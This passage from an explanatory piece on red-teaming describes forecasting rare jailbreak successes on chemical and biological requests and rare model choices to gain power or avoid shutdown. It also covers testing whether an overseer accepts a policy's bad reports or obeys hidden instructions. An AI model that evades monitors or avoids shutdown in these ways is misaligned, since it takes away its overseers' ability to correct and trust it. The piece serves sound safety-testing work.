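| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. They could still learn from the forecast that, among 100,000 prompts, at least one would probably succeed about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time,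 compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasting method also worked fairly well without hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues gave a model many sets of background instructions and measured how often it chose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most for an early warning, where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad option.

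A red team could apply the method to an overseer by submitting each bad report many times and recording how often the overseer accepts it. The team could then forecast the highest acceptance rate among the far larger number of reports a policy will write. But the forecast assumes that later reports come from the same source as the tested ones, which isn't true if the policy adapts to the overseer. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt.

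### Absent or merely rare

The method cannot forecast a failure that never occurs in the tests. If every sampled answer to every prompt is safe, each estimate of p is zero, ln p is undefined, and there are no points to fit a line to. For some substances, fewer than ten prompts produced any harmful answer in 100 tries, so Jones and colleagues sampled 500 answers per prompt instead.

More sampling will eventually reveal a rare failure but not an absent one. Even calculating probabilities directly from the model wouldn't solve this, because someone must first decide which behaviour to measure, and nobody can forecast a class of failure they haven't thought of. The forecast line also describes one fixed model receiving more prompts, so it can't show what a successor will do with an ability its predecessor lacked.

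A class of failure can be so rare in a weak system that it seems absent, then become common as an ability gradually improves. For example, an overseer might obey a hidden 30-word instruction only if it decodes every word correctly. If its errors are independent, a modest gain in per-word accuracy can make it obey far more often.

| Accuracy on each word | Chance of decoding all 30 words |
|---|---|
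| 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.12% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

If the early overseer decodes 80 percent of words correctly, a red team that makes 100 attempts has about a 12 percent chance of seeing a single failure. When word accuracy reaches 95 percent, the overseer will fail about once in five attempts. A team that measured word accuracy on harmless text would have predicted this seemingly abrupt rise in failures.

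An early overseer that couldn't decode any words would give no such warning. So when a red team looks for a particular failure and finds no instance of it, the team should test separately for each ability the failure requires. If the overseer has all of them to some degree, the failure may just be rare, and more sampling or a forecast could reveal it. If one ability is missing, the team can try to supply it artificially, as with the made-up notation, and has to repeat the test on the first successor that acquires it.
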